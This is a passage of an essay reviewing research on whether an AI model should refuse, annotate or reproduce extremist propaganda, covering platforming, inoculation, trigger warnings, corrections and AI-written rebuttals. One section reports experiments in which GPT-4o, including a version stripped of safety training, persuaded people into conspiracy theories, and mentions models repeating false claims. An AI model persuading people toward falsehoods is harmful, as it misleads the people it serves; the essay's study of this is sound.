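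The unchallenged version still included some context, because listeners heard in the introduction that some people call Robinson a neo-Nazi. A recording without an introduction might have persuaded more of them.

The interviewer's objections were weak by an editor's standards. When Robinson said that immigrants commit almost 90 percent of rapes in Sweden, the interviewer asked for his source. Robinson replied that the figure was 100 percent in some cities. The interviewer asked again, and the recording ended without anyone giving the real figure. Most of the other objections were also questions, such as whether a halt to mosque building would restrict freedom of worship. If objections this weak cancelled the effect on agreement, a note with a correct figure and a source might do better. But listeners could also hear Robinson fail to answer a simple question, and a note can't embarrass the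 author of a printed leaflet in that way.

### Why both sides can cite the same numbers

Supporters of annotation can point to the difference between the two interviews. The objections removed the whole measured effect on agreement and two-thirds of the effect on guesses about how common Robinson's views are, and they damaged his standing. The comparison with the weather report is more useful to someone who favours refusal, because the two-minute challenged interview did not improve people's opinions and made Robinson's views seem slightly more common than they seemed to the weather report group.

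Bolet and Foos describe keeping extremists off the air as an effective way to limit their reach, and tell journalists who interview them anyway to challenge them robustly. The University of Essex titled its 2025 press release *Platforming right-wing views helps normalise them*, but its first quotation from Bolet is about the importance of "a critical, challenging tone".

Which comparison applies to a model depends partly on who supplies the text. A pupil who pastes an English leaflet into a chat has already read it, so refusing cannot prevent that. The choice is then whether to add notes, and the experiment supports adding them. If the pupil asks for the leaflet by title, refusal might keep them from reading it at all, so the comparison with the weather report matters. Translation falls between the two, because the user may have a text but be unable to read it.

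### Where the comparison with a chatbot fails

| In the experiment | When a model answers | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| A living activist with followers speaks | The author is often dead and the movement defunct | A 1936 leaflet may say less about what people believe today |
| People listen to a voice | People read, and can skip or reread | Listeners could not skip the objections, while readers can |
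| A professional journalist objects, knowing the subject | A model writes the notes in seconds | Some notes will be wrong, vague or beside the point |
| A survey company supplies the listeners | The user chose the text | Someone seeking propaganda may be better informed, or already sympathetic |
| The control group hears the weather | The user is refused | A refusal may annoy people or make them curious |
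| Questions follow at once | Users go on with their lives | Either effect could fade within a day, or fade at different speeds |

The researchers asked their questions immediately for an ethical reason: they wanted to tell participants which claims were false as soon as possible. After that correction, they could no longer measure how long the recording's influence would have lasted.

Bolet and Foos made the unchallenged British interview largely by cutting the objections out of a challenged one. A user does the same by asking a model for an annotated passage without the comments. In this respect the experiment is a closer match to annotation than it looks, so the difference between the two recordings' effects is a fair first guess at what readers lose when someone removes the notes.

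### A French test with written corrections

The unchallenged interview had similar effects in the Australian and British samples, which is a partial replication. The challenged interview was tested in only one country, using a single recording of one man. No independent team appears to have repeated that part of the experiment by the end of 2026, so an earlier French study is the best available check.

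Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2018), in *Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics*, used written material, which is closer to a chatbot's answer. In March 2017, during the presidential campaign, they divided 2,480 people in five regions where the extreme right was strong into four groups. One group read misleading statements on immigration by Marine Le Pen, the extreme-right candidate. A second read the same statements followed by official figures, a third read only the figures, and the fourth read nothing.

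Readers who saw Le Pen's statements and then the correct figures gave more accurate answers than those who read nothing. The share who accepted her argument that refugees come for economic reasons rose by 13 percentage points among those who read only her statements, and by 7 among those who also saw the figures. But the share who intended to vote for her rose by 5 points whether or not readers saw the figures.

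Barrera and colleagues think salience, meaning how much an issue is on people's minds, explains this. Reading about immigration, even in official statistics, reminded voters of the issue Le Pen campaigned on. The group that read only the official figures was no less likely to vote for her than the group that read nothing. Correcting a claim cannot remove this effect because the correction concerns the same issue.

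This is a reason not to judge notes by whether readers learn the facts, but it applies less to old documents. Le Pen was on the ballot a few weeks later, so readers who began to worry about immigration could vote for her. Readers of a Nazi schoolbook can't vote for its author, though a current party with similar themes might benefit. The French readers also received the figures as a separate text after all the statements, so the study tested something more like an appendix than notes attached to each claim.

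### The case against giving extremists oxygen

Journalists had argued about this problem for years before anyone ran these experiments. For *The Oxygen of Amplification*, Phillips (2018) interviewed 50 people with close knowledge of the news media about coverage of internet trolls, conspiracy theorists and white nationalists around the 2016 American election. Phillips concluded that the coverage, even when it was critical, gave these groups "a level of visibility and legitimacy" that even they could hardly believe.

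The argument is that even a critical article introduces an obscure figure to a large audience. Repetition makes hateful views seem ordinary, and other outlets feel obliged to report what their competitors have reported. Extremists who wanted attention also learn that the tactic works and use it again. This last harm can occur even if every reader rejects the message, because the coverage still rewards the person who sent it.

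Phillips also gives an almost equally long list of what can go wrong when reporters ignore a story, and does not call for silence. A less careful reporter may cover it badly, worse information may fill the gap, and the ideology may flourish unopposed. Phillips advises reporters to ask first whether the material has passed a "tipping point", meaning it has spread beyond the community where it began, and then whether a story would do any good and whom it could hurt.

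Later work has mostly extended the argument rather than tested it. In *The platforming is the point*, Thompson and Sengul (2025) apply it to prominent interviews with Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and the politician Marjorie Taylor Greene, and argue that well-meaning journalists have helped the far right. In *Journalistic roles in light of populism* (Wolleschensky and Sehl, 2026), representatives of Germany's public broadcasters admitted some mistakes in their early coverage of the populist party AfD, and some believed that the broadcasters had contributed to its rise. They still aimed not to exclude populists. These are informed opinions from people who saw the coverage being made, but none of the three studies measured what audiences believed before and after. The 2-point rise after the challenged British interview is better evidence for the amplification argument than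 anything in these studies, though the rise is small.

A newspaper editor puts a story in front of thousands of people who never asked about it, and rival editors copy it. A chatbot answering a single request is much less likely to introduce the public to an unknown extremist, unless it brings up the extremist's text unprompted. An attacker who wrote a manifesto also gets less reward from a chatbot, because private conversations can't be counted the way headlines can. A recent attacker would still get some, because admirers would soon discover that a popular chatbot recites the manifesto on request.

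### Leaving a denier unanswered

The best-known experimental evidence against the advice to stay away comes from Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, psychologists at the University of Erfurt. In 2019 they published six online experiments with 1,773 participants in total, five on vaccination and one on climate change. Participants heard or read an interview with someone who denied the science. In some versions an advocate for science answered the denier, and in others nobody did.

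The advocate used one of two methods, or both. If the denier says that nobody should accept a vaccine until it is 100 percent safe, the advocate can reply with facts about the vaccine's safety record. The advocate can also name the trick, which is to demand a level of safety that no medical product, including aspirin, can meet.

The denier did the most damage when nobody answered. Schmid and Betsch measured attitudes towards vaccination or climate action before and after, and found them about half a standard deviation better when an advocate was present. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and half of one is conventionally considered a medium-sized difference. Both methods helped, and using them together was not clearly better than using either alone. Rebuttals also helped among American conservatives and people who distrusted vaccines, the groups in which one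 might have feared a backlash, although the researchers treat those comparisons as only suggestive.

These results suggest that an annotator's note with either a short correction or a sentence explaining how the passage manipulates its reader may be nearly as good as a note with both. The note's tone also doesn't seem to matter much. Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, ran four further experiments with 3,226 Americans on vaccination and genetically modified food. Rebuttals worked again, and hostility between the two sides made little difference to how persuasive the rebuttals were.

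Vaccine denial is easier to rebut than racial hatred, because the audience wants to stay healthy and there is a body of research to cite, whereas much propaganda works by making its readers feel contempt. These experiments also have a more basic weakness as evidence against refusal. When the advocate stayed away, the audience still heard the denier, so that condition corresponds to showing the text without annotations. When a model refuses, the user doesn't see the text unless they find it elsewhere.

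In five of the six experiments by Schmid and Betsch, the debate generally left people's attitudes or intentions worse than before, even when an advocate took part. They therefore made an exception to their advice. If an advocate's refusal to appear would cause the organisers to cancel the debate, the advocate should refuse.

Their exception is much the same as Phillips's tipping point, because both make the decision depend on whether people will encounter the material anyway. For a model, the question is how many refused users go on to find the text elsewhere.

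### How many refused users would have to find the text?

The British figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a share *p* of refused users finds the bare text elsewhere and the rest never see it. Those who find it raise their guesses about public agreement by 6 points, as after the unchallenged interview. If the model annotates instead, every user's guess rises by 2 points. The average cost per user is then:

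refusal = 6*p*

annotation = 2

The two are equal when *p* = 2 ÷ 6, or one-third. If half of the refused users find the text, refusal does an average of 3 points of harm, so annotation is better. If a fifth find it, the average harm is 1.2 points, so refusal is better.

Annotation may also reach people who would otherwise never have seen the text. Some users will ask only because they have heard that the model answers, and others will read a copy that a friend passes on. Let *n* be the number of such new readers for each original user, and assume that they too see the notes. The cost of annotation per original user becomes 2(1 + *n*), and the break-even point becomes:

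*p* = (1 + *n*) ÷ 3

With one new reader for every two original users (*n* = 0.5), half of the refused users would have to find the bare text before annotation was the better choice. With two new readers for every original user (*n* = 2), all of the refused users would have to find it. With more than two, annotation is worse than refusal on this measure, however many refused users find the text.

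Users who remove the notes have a similar effect. If there are no new readers but a quarter of users get a clean copy on request, the average harm from annotation is 3 points (three-quarters of 2 plus a quarter of 6), and the break-even point rises from a third to a half.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Notes on a document work as well as the interviewer's objections did, and bare text works like the unchallenged interview.
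- People who request propaganda react like members of a survey panel.
- The refusal itself has no effect, and refused users who don't find the bare text find nothing else, neither a good critical edition nor an admiring one.
- The effects last equally long, and reading more than one such text doesn't change them.
- Each point does the same harm, even when the reader's earlier guess was too low.

The third assumption is probably the furthest from the truth. Refusal would be less harmful than the formula implies if a user who is refused a chapter of *Mein Kampf* finds the free Munich edition, but much more harmful if the user lands on a neo-Nazi site with a welcoming forum, and either might happen. The 2-point estimate is also shaky, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty from sampling) of about 1 point. The break-even share would be 17 percent if the true effect were 1 point and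 50 percent if it were 3 points.

The answer can change if the outcome is people's own agreement with the extremist views. The unchallenged interview raised agreement by about 4 points and the challenged one didn't raise it, so refusal would raise average agreement by 4*p* points and annotation would not raise it. Annotation is then better even if only one refused user in a hundred finds the bare text, and new readers make no difference as long as they see the notes. Whether a model should annotate therefore depends on how much weight its developer gives to people thinking extremist views are more common when their own opinions haven't changed.

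Nobody has measured *p*, and it must vary widely from text to text. It should be high for *Mein Kampf*, but it may be close to zero for a leaflet that exists only in an archive's scans and in a language few people read, because a refused user could not find a translation elsewhere. For such a leaflet, the formula favours refusal, but it counts only harm and omits the loss to a historian who needs the translation.

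## Experiments on warnings, rebuttals and AI-written counterarguments

The British interview experiment couldn't separate the effect of its introduction from that of the objections. An annotated answer may also combine several parts, including a preface, a warning label and notes on particular claims. Psychologists have tested these parts separately, but mostly on misinformation about health, politics or trivia and rarely on hateful texts.

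### Preparing readers before they see the text

The psychologist William McGuire began testing inoculation in the early 1960s, partly to help protect people from brainwashing. The comparison is with a vaccine, which trains the body on a weakened germ. A model that used inoculation on the teacher's Nazi school reader would write a short preface in three steps. Suppose the passage is a story in which a Jewish trader cheats a farmer:

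1. The warning tells pupils that the author wanted to turn children against their neighbours, and that stories like this often succeeded.
2. The weakened argument states the trick plainly: one trader in the story is dishonest, so readers should distrust all Jewish traders.
3. The rebuttal points out that the author invented the trader, who therefore proves nothing about real people.

Pupils then read the story with an answer already in mind.

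Braddock (2018), in *The Efficacy of Communicative Inoculation as Counter-Radicalization*, tested inoculation messages against extremist propaganda. In June 2018, 357 Americans read a left-wing or right-wing extremist text. Of these, 266 first read an inoculation message from either a researcher or a former extremist. The inoculated readers gave the extremist group an average credibility score of 46.8, compared with 56.5 among the others. Their intention to support the group averaged 35.4, compared with 45.0. Both gaps are about 0.3 standard deviations, which is modest for a single message but worth having if it takes only two or three sentences.

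The credibility score measures something close to a pamphlet author's respectability. Critics of handsome editions worry most that they make such authors look respectable, so a preface may help. It made no difference whether the warning came from the researcher or the former extremist. That is mildly encouraging for using chatbots, which have no personal history to draw on, although Braddock didn't test a machine as the source.

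In *Vaccinating Against Hate*, Braddock (2019) attributes the drop in support to two causes. Inoculated readers found the group less credible, and they felt more reactance, the resistance people feel when they notice someone trying to persuade them. Relying on reactance is risky for an annotator, because readers can resist the preface as easily as the propaganda, for example when the annotator tells pupils what they must feel.

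Braddock reports no follow-up, so it is unclear how long the protection lasted. The inoculation messages also rebutted claims from the same side of politics as the propaganda that followed, and they might have been less effective against arguments they were not written to rebut. A model has an advantage here over a public information campaign because it can read the passage before writing the preface.

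### Learning the recruiter's tricks

In *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques* (2021), Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues used a 15-minute online game to teach people how extremists recruit, instead of rebutting extremist claims. The player is chief recruitment officer of the Anti-Ice Freedom Front, which wants to blow up the polar ice caps with nuclear weapons. The player picks out a vulnerable person on social media, gains their trust, isolates them from friends and pushes them to act. The researchers made the organisation absurd and cast the player as the manipulator partly so that nobody would feel patronised.

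Saleh and colleagues randomly assigned 291 people in the United Kingdom to play either the recruitment game or *Tetris*. Everyone rated six invented WhatsApp conversations for manipulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after playing. Afterwards, the average rating was 6.22 among people who played the recruitment game and 5.64 among those who played *Tetris*, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. The recruitment game's players also became better at spotting which invented people a recruiter might target, by 0.81 standard deviations. For comparison, the researchers cite a review of 41 earlier inoculation experiments with an average effect of 0.43.

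These large effects are on recognising tricks, which is easier to change than belief. All six conversations were manipulative, so a player who had become suspicious of every message would have scored just as well. The test of recognising vulnerable people was better designed because it included two profiles of people at no special risk, and the game didn't change how players rated those. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether players' beliefs changed or whether players would resist a real recruiter.

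They tested people straight after the game. The best evidence on longer periods comes from *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, which reports five experiments. In the first, people read an inoculation message about climate science and then saw a misleading petition immediately, about 10 days later or about 30 days later. Across all five, the protection people gained from texts and videos could last a month, while the protection they gained from games faded sooner. Repeating the lesson helped people remember it. A model's preface only has to work while someone is reading the text, but a pupil who sees the same story on a website next term will have to rely on what they remember.

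Inoculation can also be much shorter than a game. The University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation* describes 90-second clips about techniques such as scapegoating, made with a Google unit and shown in YouTube's advertising slots. It is unclear whether such lessons reduce extremism in ordinary life. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Lavie-Driver, two of whom helped to create the field, write in *The efficacy and effectiveness of counter-extremism interventions* that researchers still poorly understand what makes such interventions succeed outside the laboratory.

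### Labels that warn of distress

The developers of talkie, the model trained on texts from before 1931, cover a suspect answer with a notice and a "Show it anyway" button. The notice resembles a trigger warning, which tells people that something ahead may upset them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, by Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), combines the results of every experiment they could find on such warnings. Their search turned up 407 articles, and 12 studies met their criteria, according to The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a summary by suicide prevention researchers.

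The only reliable effect of the warnings was that people felt worse while they waited for the material. The warnings did not make people less upset when they saw it, and they did not improve learning. Most participants in these studies were trauma survivors, the group that trigger warnings are supposed to help most.

Warnings also failed to keep people away. In some studies they had no effect on whether people looked at the material, and in certain circumstances they made people more likely to look. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the researchers suggested this was a "forbidden fruit" effect. The evidence is too mixed to say that a warning on a Nazi leaflet would attract readers, but it gives developers no reason to expect a warning to deter readers.

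*Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* reports a survey in which 48 percent of students believed that a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71 percent thought it would lead others to. Only 22 percent expected it to draw them in. Developers who add a warning because it seems protective are making the same guess that most students made about other people. A warning may still be worth adding for other reasons. According to The Mental Elf, many young people say they want the choice, and somebody whose family survived a massacre may reasonably want a moment's notice before seeing a photograph of it.

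These experiments tested warnings about distress, so they don't show that warnings about falsehood are useless. Telling a pupil that a document may be upsetting gives them no reason to doubt it, since true accounts of atrocities are upsetting too. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* tested three ways of labelling political headlines as fake news, with 541 participants. A warning placed before a false headline worked very well at first, and even stopped people from preferring false stories that suited their party. But when participants saw the headlines again two weeks later without labels, many believed them.

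### Does a rebuttal spread the claim?

A rebuttal usually has to repeat what it rebuts. People tend to judge familiar statements as truer than new ones (the illusory truth effect). One explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and readers mistake that ease for accuracy. Another is that readers assume a statement they see often has many believers. If either is right, the note "Jews did not poison the wells" might leave some readers with a vague memory of Jews and poisoned wells. Psychologists feared this result, which they call a familiarity backfire effect, and for years advised against repeating a myth while correcting it.

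The evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer comes mainly from studies of statements shown without any indication of whether they were true. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* sorted 360 measured effects by what participants learned when they first saw a statement. In 287 cases they got no indication of whether it was true, and in only 40 was it marked as false.

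Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested the case in which a backfire seemed most likely, when readers first hear of a claim from its correction. A user who asks a model about an obscure leaflet is in the same situation. The researchers used six false statements that hardly anyone knew and six true ones. Each correction was deliberately minimal, consisting of the statement, the word "FALSE" and a red cross. The three experiments had 1,718 participants in total.

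To see what people really believed, the researchers asked questions that depended on a claim without repeating it. A higher score, from 0 to 10, means that a person reasoned as though the false claims were true. The second experiment had conditions that match a model's three basic choices quite well:

| What people saw | Closest equivalent | Score at once | Score a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false claims alone | Bare text | 5.22 | 5.51 |
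| The claims, then the corrections | Text followed by notes | 3.49 | 4.98 |
| Only the corrections, which repeat the claims | Short quotation inside a rebuttal | 3.65 | 4.99 |
| Nothing | Refusal | 5.01 (tested once) | |

The corrections at first brought scores well below those of people who had seen nothing, but this advantage disappeared within a week. By then, people who had seen the corrections were no more misled than people who had never heard of the claims, while people who had seen the claims alone scored half a point worse. On this measure, annotated text ended up level with refusal, and unannotated text did worst.

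The other two experiments had mostly similar results. In the first experiment, people who saw only the corrections scored 5.40 a week later, slightly above the 5.06 of those who saw nothing. Because of this small backfire, the researchers repeated the test twice. The backfire did not return in the second experiment. In the third, they made some people memorise patterns of dots while reading, to make the correction harder to absorb. Even these distracted readers scored 5.08, compared with 5.11 for people who saw nothing, and readers with an easy memory task scored 4.74.

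Other attempts to produce the effect have had similar results. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) failed to replicate an earlier study in which correcting vaccine myths had backfired. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) tested corrections in short news stories with 1,156 participants. In one story, a football club says that a player's absence was not due to a failed drug test, although nobody has mentioned drugs before. Such corrections did not make readers reason as though the denied claim were true, either immediately or a week later.

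Prike and colleagues found a possible exception in stories where readers had reason to distrust the correction. Results were mixed, and some corrections may have backfired. Many extremist texts warn readers that journalists, professors and now AI companies will lie to them, so a committed believer may take a model's note as confirmation of that warning.

These experiments also did not measure the normalization effect. They used false claims drawn from curiosities and minor news, and did not ask participants how many other people believed them. A note on an obscure pamphlet could pass every test Ecker and colleagues used and still make the pamphlet's claims seem more widely held, as the challenged interview in Britain did.

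### Remembering the text and forgetting the warning

During the Second World War, psychologists showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and found that it had changed their opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Psychologists named this delayed increase the sleeper effect. One explanation was that the soldiers at first discounted the film because the army had made it, but later stopped connecting it with its source, so their doubts faded much as Ecker's corrections did. By the same process, someone who reads a persuasive leaflet with a warning attached might later remember the argument without the warning.

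For decades experimenters had trouble reproducing the sleeper effect. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of results in which people read, heard or watched a message along with a reason to discount it. The reason was usually that the source was not credible, and sometimes a statement that the message was false. The second test of persuasion came on average 18 days after the message.

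Agreement with the discounted messages rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations between the two tests. It rose by the same amount among people who had seen no message, so on average there was no true sleeper effect. Messages from credible sources lost influence over time (0.21 standard deviations), while discounted ones didn't. The warning made readers more wary at first, but its advantage then shrank.

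The average combines results that differed with the timing of the warning. Agreement rose by 0.25 standard deviations when the reason for doubt came after the message and the readers cared about the subject, knew it well or saw the message more than once. It did not rise when the same kind of warning came first. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues had found the same pattern in 17 experiments. They argued that the message and the warning act like two opposing messages, and that whichever comes second fades faster.

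People who ask a model for a historical document are interested, close readers, and for them a disclaimer at the end seems to be the worst arrangement. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes why order might matter. Readers who know from the start that a source is unreliable can build that into their understanding of the text, while readers who learn it later have to store it separately and may lose the connection between the warning and the text.

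But Kumkale and Albarracín's figures also show the limits of a warning that says only whom to distrust. Immediately after reading, people who had received such a warning still agreed with the message more than people who had never seen it, by 0.19 standard deviations, and at the later test the gap was 0.30. A label such as "Nazi propaganda, 1936" gives the same kind of reason for doubt. The British listeners who knew that Tommy Robinson was a far-right activist and agreed with him more anyway fit this pattern.

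Hardly any of the 72 results came from tests of a warning beside the text, where the Munich editors put theirs. Four came from a study published in 1951, which printed the name of the discredited source on the same page as an article about subjects such as antihistamines or atomic submarines. Agreement rose over time in all four, by 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations, but the groups were so small that chance could explain each rise. The study also tested the effect of naming a source, rather than of adding a note that answers its argument.

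One later experiment suggests the opposite about timing. In 2021, Nadia Brashier and colleagues showed 2,683 people true and false headlines with a "true" or "false" tag before, during or just after each one. A week later, people who had seen the tags after each headline made about 25 percent fewer mistakes than people who had seen none. Tags during reading cut mistakes by about 9 percent, and tags before reading by about 6 percent. Perhaps the late tag worked as feedback, because readers had just judged the headline and could learn from being told they were wrong.

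The two results may apply to different kinds of reading. A headline contains one claim, which a tag can settle at once, but a propaganda leaflet builds an argument over several pages, and a reader who wasn't warned may have accepted most of it by the end. An annotator can use both findings, because a note placed after one claim also comes before the next.

### When a model writes the rebuttal

All of these corrections were the same for every reader. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested rebuttals that a model wrote for each person. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it in their own words and give their evidence. Each then discussed it for about eight minutes, over three rounds of messages, with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue the person out of the belief. A control group chatted with the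 model about something harmless.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average, for example from 80 to about 64 on a 100-point scale. About a quarter of the participants ended up below the midpoint of the scale. The effect had not faded when the researchers contacted people again two months later, which is rare in this field. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false.

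Follow-up work by the same team suggests that the model persuaded people by presenting facts. When the researchers stopped it from using evidence, the effect disappeared.

In 2025, members of the team worked with the Anti-Defamation League to recruit more than 1,200 Americans who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. After talking with a model that answered their reasons with facts, participants believed the theories about 16 percent less, and some of the effect remained a month later. Those who had started with a poor opinion of Jews also came to like them somewhat better, which suggests that, for some people at least, the dislike partly depends on the false belief. In the French experiment, by contrast, correcting Marine Le Pen's figures had not lost her any votes.

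Participants in the dialogues gave their own reasons for their beliefs, so the model could address those reasons. A note responds to the pamphlet's author and may miss what persuaded the reader. Participants could also reply and challenge weak points in the model's argument. In another 2025 study, with nearly 77,000 participants, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a model about politics was about 40 to 50 percent more persuasive than a single written message from the same model. Notes are written messages, so the dialogue results probably overstate what notes alone can do. A model could make up some of the difference by asking which parts of the passage the reader found convincing.

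The people in these experiments had also agreed to talk to a chatbot for a study, whereas a committed neo-Nazi who wants an unannotated copy of a leaflet can close the chat after the first correction.

### The same skill in the wrong direction

In experiments published in 2026, Costello and colleagues tested whether an AI model could talk people into a conspiracy theory as well as out of one. GPT-4o discussed a theory with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about it, arguing against it with some and for it with others. A version with its safety training removed raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the ordinary version raised belief almost as much. Participants rated the model that misled them more favourably than the one that corrected them, and came away trusting AI more.

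The experiments also had two reassuring results. A second conversation, in which the model corrected its earlier claims, reversed the new beliefs. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting a theory, because little accurate information supports one.

That instruction matters more for annotation than for ordinary chat. A model annotating a pamphlet is working from a page of false claims, and the audits show that some models repeat such claims or soften the facts about a massacre. If a confident note can change a reader's mind, it can do so even when it is wrong. In Hackenburg's study, the training and prompting that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a developer who rewarded a model for how many readers its notes converted would risk getting less accurate notes.

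### Telling readers that a model wrote the notes

The Munich notes carry the authority of four named historians. Readers might dismiss notes labeled as AI-written. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave a third group no author. The message moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average. More than nine in ten readers believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly change how much the message persuaded readers or how accurate they thought it was.

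In a related experiment with 955 people, Esther Boissin and colleagues had a model argue against conspiracy theories while introducing itself as either an AI or a human expert. The model was about equally effective either way. A developer therefore has little to lose by disclosing that an AI wrote the notes, and doing so gives historians a reason to check them.

If the AI label doesn't make readers trust good notes less, though, it probably won't make them trust bad ones less either. A source that readers can look up is more useful than a disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. Few people have strong feelings about who explains the pay of student athletes, but a reader who already believes that Jews control the technology companies may react very differently to a note from one of those companies' models. Prike's mixed results with distrusted corrections show why that could matter.

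None of these experiments gave people a hateful document that a model had annotated. Braddock used real extremist arguments but put all the warnings and rebuttals before the text. Ecker and colleagues placed corrections beside the claims, but the claims were trivia. Costello's team had a model write rebuttals but didn't give it a document to rebut. Applying these findings to an annotated leaflet means assuming that methods that work separately also work together.

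### Building an annotated answer

On that assumption, the results support putting the most important context before the quotation, because readers who learn of a reason for doubt only at the end may later forget it. Two or three sentences are enough to explain who wrote the text, what the author wanted from the reader and which trick to look out for. A warning that the text may be distressing can't replace this context. If a developer wants to include one for readers who may be upset, it should be separate and brief, and it shouldn't be counted as a correction.

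Notes belong directly after the claims they answer. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* cites a review that recommends tying each correction clearly to the original falsehood, so that people remember the two together. The note can repeat the claim, since most tests have not found that repeating a claim to correct it helps spread it.

A note's effect should last longer if it gives specific facts than if it gives only a verdict. The corrections that wore off within a week said only "FALSE". Ecker and colleagues had deliberately left out the explanation because earlier work showed that details help people remember a correction. The conversations that still had an effect after two months contained a lot of evidence. For the story about the trader, a useful note might say what the publisher told teachers to do with the book, or what had already happened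 to Jewish shopkeepers in the town where pupils were using it, with a source for either fact. It should leave out the reminder that antisemitism is wrong, which adds no information and makes the reader more likely to resist.

A model should quote only as much of a text as it can answer. In Ecker's second experiment, only the uncorrected false claims left people more misled a week later. If a page makes ten false claims and the model has good answers to four, quoting the whole page leaves six uncorrected. The model would do better to quote the four with notes and describe the rest.

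That rule works better for the teacher, who needs an example, than for the archivist, who needs the complete text. For a complete transcription, the model can put its notes in a separate column, numbered by line. If a pupil asks for a second paragraph of the school reader, the model can provide that too, with its own notes.
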